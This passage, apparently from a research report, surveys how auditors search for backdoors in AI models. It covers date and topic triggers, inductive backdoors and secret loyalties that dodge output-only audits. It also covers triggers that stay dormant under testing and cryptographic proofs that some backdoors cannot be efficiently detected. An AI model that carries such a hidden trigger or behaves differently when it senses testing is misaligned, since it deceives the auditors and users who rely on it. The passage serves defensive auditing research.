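Researchers can also train a classifier on the weights of many models, some clean and some backdoored, and use it to classify a new one. The Lazarus detector described earlier is a small example. This approach needs no trigger, but training hundreds of large language models would be very expensive, and the classifier learns to recognise the kinds of backdoor in its training set. A positive result can justify a longer search, but it doesn't give the auditor the triggered input needed for a subnetwork comparison.

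### Conditions that are not strings

A trigger may be a date, a topic, a writing style or a sign that someone is testing the model. Such triggers are in some respects easier to search for. Combining 100 dates, 1,000 topics and 20 styles gives 2 million possibilities, and testing them at 1,000 a second would take about half an hour. The auditor would still need several prompts for each combination and a way to recognise the payload. Ordinary testing may also satisfy a broad condition by accident, which gives an attacker a reason to choose a narrow one.

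Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to find such a condition when the payload is known. Using only prompts without the trigger, they searched for a steering vector that made the model produce the payload. They then compared the vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If it closely matched a feature for the year 2028, for example, the year was a candidate trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

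An autoencoder trained on text without the trigger may also lack the relevant feature, as the tests on Gaperon suggested. It is more likely to have a feature for a trigger that is a year or a topic than for one that is a random Latin phrase, because years and topics appear often in ordinary text.

A model can even learn a trigger that appears nowhere in the poisoned data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted that film's malevolent goals. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising. Microsoft's scanner would recover little from such a model, because the model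 would have memorised no example linking the year to the behaviour.

A secret loyalty is even less specific, because there may be no fixed trigger or payload to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker gives the model a general goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model works out when and how to act on it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built simple secret loyalties into Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extremely harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. They otherwise behaved normally, and they evaded audits that examined only their outputs, including one in which an AI system questioned them automatically.

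If a backdoor activates only when the model seems to be in real use, the audit itself may keep it dormant, since even a million artificial test prompts may all lack the trigger. Records of real use would make better candidate inputs. The auditor could also take one real task, vary details such as file names, timestamps and the apparent importance of the outcome, and compare the model's internal states as well as its answers.

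The evidence that extraction works on such conditions is mostly indirect. Anthropic could separate the activations of its date-triggered models by year, and in a much smaller model, one of Kumar's features responded to the year. Both results show that the condition is detectable inside the models, but neither identifies a subnetwork that connects it to the insecure code. Chapagain and colleagues pruned BERT models with grammatical and stylistic triggers, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate worked almost as well.

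Date triggers suit extraction best because the auditor can change "2023" to "2024" and leave every other token in place. Rewriting a prompt in another style changes most of its tokens, so the auditor has no matching position to copy an activation from. They would have to average over many prompts and control for everything else the rewrite changed.

### Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

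The searches above fail for practical reasons that better methods might overcome. But cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would defeat every efficient method, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that an auditor who only submits inputs and reads outputs can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can inspect the weights.

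The narrower result does cover inspection of the weights, but only for certain networks with a single layer of random features, where training adjusts just how the network combines them. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. An efficient auditor can't distinguish the tampered model from one trained honestly, even with the architecture, the weights and the training data. These networks are much simpler than those in use today.

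*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its attack, Sparse Backdoor, hides a faint pattern in the weights under random noise.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
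| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Nobody can forge signatures efficiently |
| Random features | Certain single-layer networks | Weights, architecture and training data | A cryptographic or statistical problem is hard (sparse PCA for ReLU networks) |
| Sparse Backdoor | Trained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Weights and the data distribution, but no trigger | Sparse PCA is hard |

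Choudhary and colleagues note that other researchers have extended undetectability to arbitrary networks, including language models. That work depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling programs so that equivalent ones can't be told apart.

### Sparse Backdoor and the sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version of the problem, an observer receives *t* vectors with *d* entries each and has to decide which of two distributions produced them:

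pure noise: *y* ~ N(0, *I*)

noise with a hidden direction: *y* ~ N(0, *I* + θ*vv*<sup>T</sup>)

In pure noise, the entries are independent and each has variance 1. In the alternative, the variance along a secret direction *v* is 1 + θ. This direction is sparse, with only *k* of its *d* entries nonzero.

Someone who doesn't know *v* has to search for it before measuring the variance along it. With *d* = 512 and *k* = 22, there are about 10<sup>38</sup> ways to choose its nonzero entries. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but researchers believe that no efficient method works when *k* is at most about √*d* and θ is small enough relative to *k*√(log *d* / *t*). This belief rests on the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether a random network of points contains a hidden group that are all connected to one another, though nobody has proved that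 either problem is hard.

In Sparse Backdoor, Choudhary and colleagues prove that an efficient method for telling the backdoored classifier from a clean reference would also solve sparse PCA. The clean reference is the original classifier with the noise but without the hidden pattern. The vectors in the sparse PCA problem are the changes to the weights leading into individual neurons.

The proof requires a clean reference, so it assumes that the original classifier prefers its chosen label by a clear margin on nearly all inputs and that the noise is too weak to overcome that margin. It also assumes a fixed number of layers and a hidden pattern faint enough to be in the range where sparse PCA is hard. The auditor may know how the attack works in general, but not the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random choices.

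The guarantee is asymptotic. An efficient auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider, but the guarantee gives no figure for a layer of a particular width. The experiments suggest that this limitation matters. On CIFAR-10, the noise-only version of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored version 78.3%, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could separate most of these models with an ordinary accuracy test. The two versions of the vision transformer were much harder to tell apart this way, averaging 97.5% and 97.3%.

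Three existing detectors, including *Neural Cleanse*, did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues scored each detector by the absolute difference between its detection rate on the backdoored models and its false alarm rate on the reference models. The average score was 0.12, where a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score about 0. For example, a detector that flagged 30% of backdoored models and 18% of reference models would score 0.12.

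The choice of reference also limits what the theorem means in practice. Honest developers don't normally add this kind of noise to a finished classifier, so an auditor might be able to detect the noise itself. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must classify the noisy reference as clean, because that reference behaves like the original and has no backdoor. That is correct if the auditor must decide whether a backdoor exists. But a cautious site could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, even though this would exclude some harmless ones.

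### What the proofs leave open

These results don't rule out locating a backdoor once the auditor has a triggered input. The Sparse Backdoor proof assumes the auditor doesn't know the trigger. An auditor who did could distinguish the two models by comparing their outputs. The trigger also shifts activations along the secret direction in each affected layer, so averaging the difference between triggered and clean activations, as in trigger-activated change, should give an estimate of that direction. The auditor could then ablate that direction and check whether the payload disappears.

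The theorems also show only that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, so other backdoors may still be detectable. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web doesn't control the final weights, so they can't carefully add noise to them. The resulting backdoor may leave memorised text, unusual attention or large changes from a trusted base model. How often this happens has to be measured, and most experiments so far have used backdoors that researchers planted by heavy fine-tuning.

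It may be possible to repair a model even when its hidden behaviour can't be detected, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on repair. They tried fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, with mixed results. The attack success rate on traffic signs fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 99% or higher for two of the three kinds of network.
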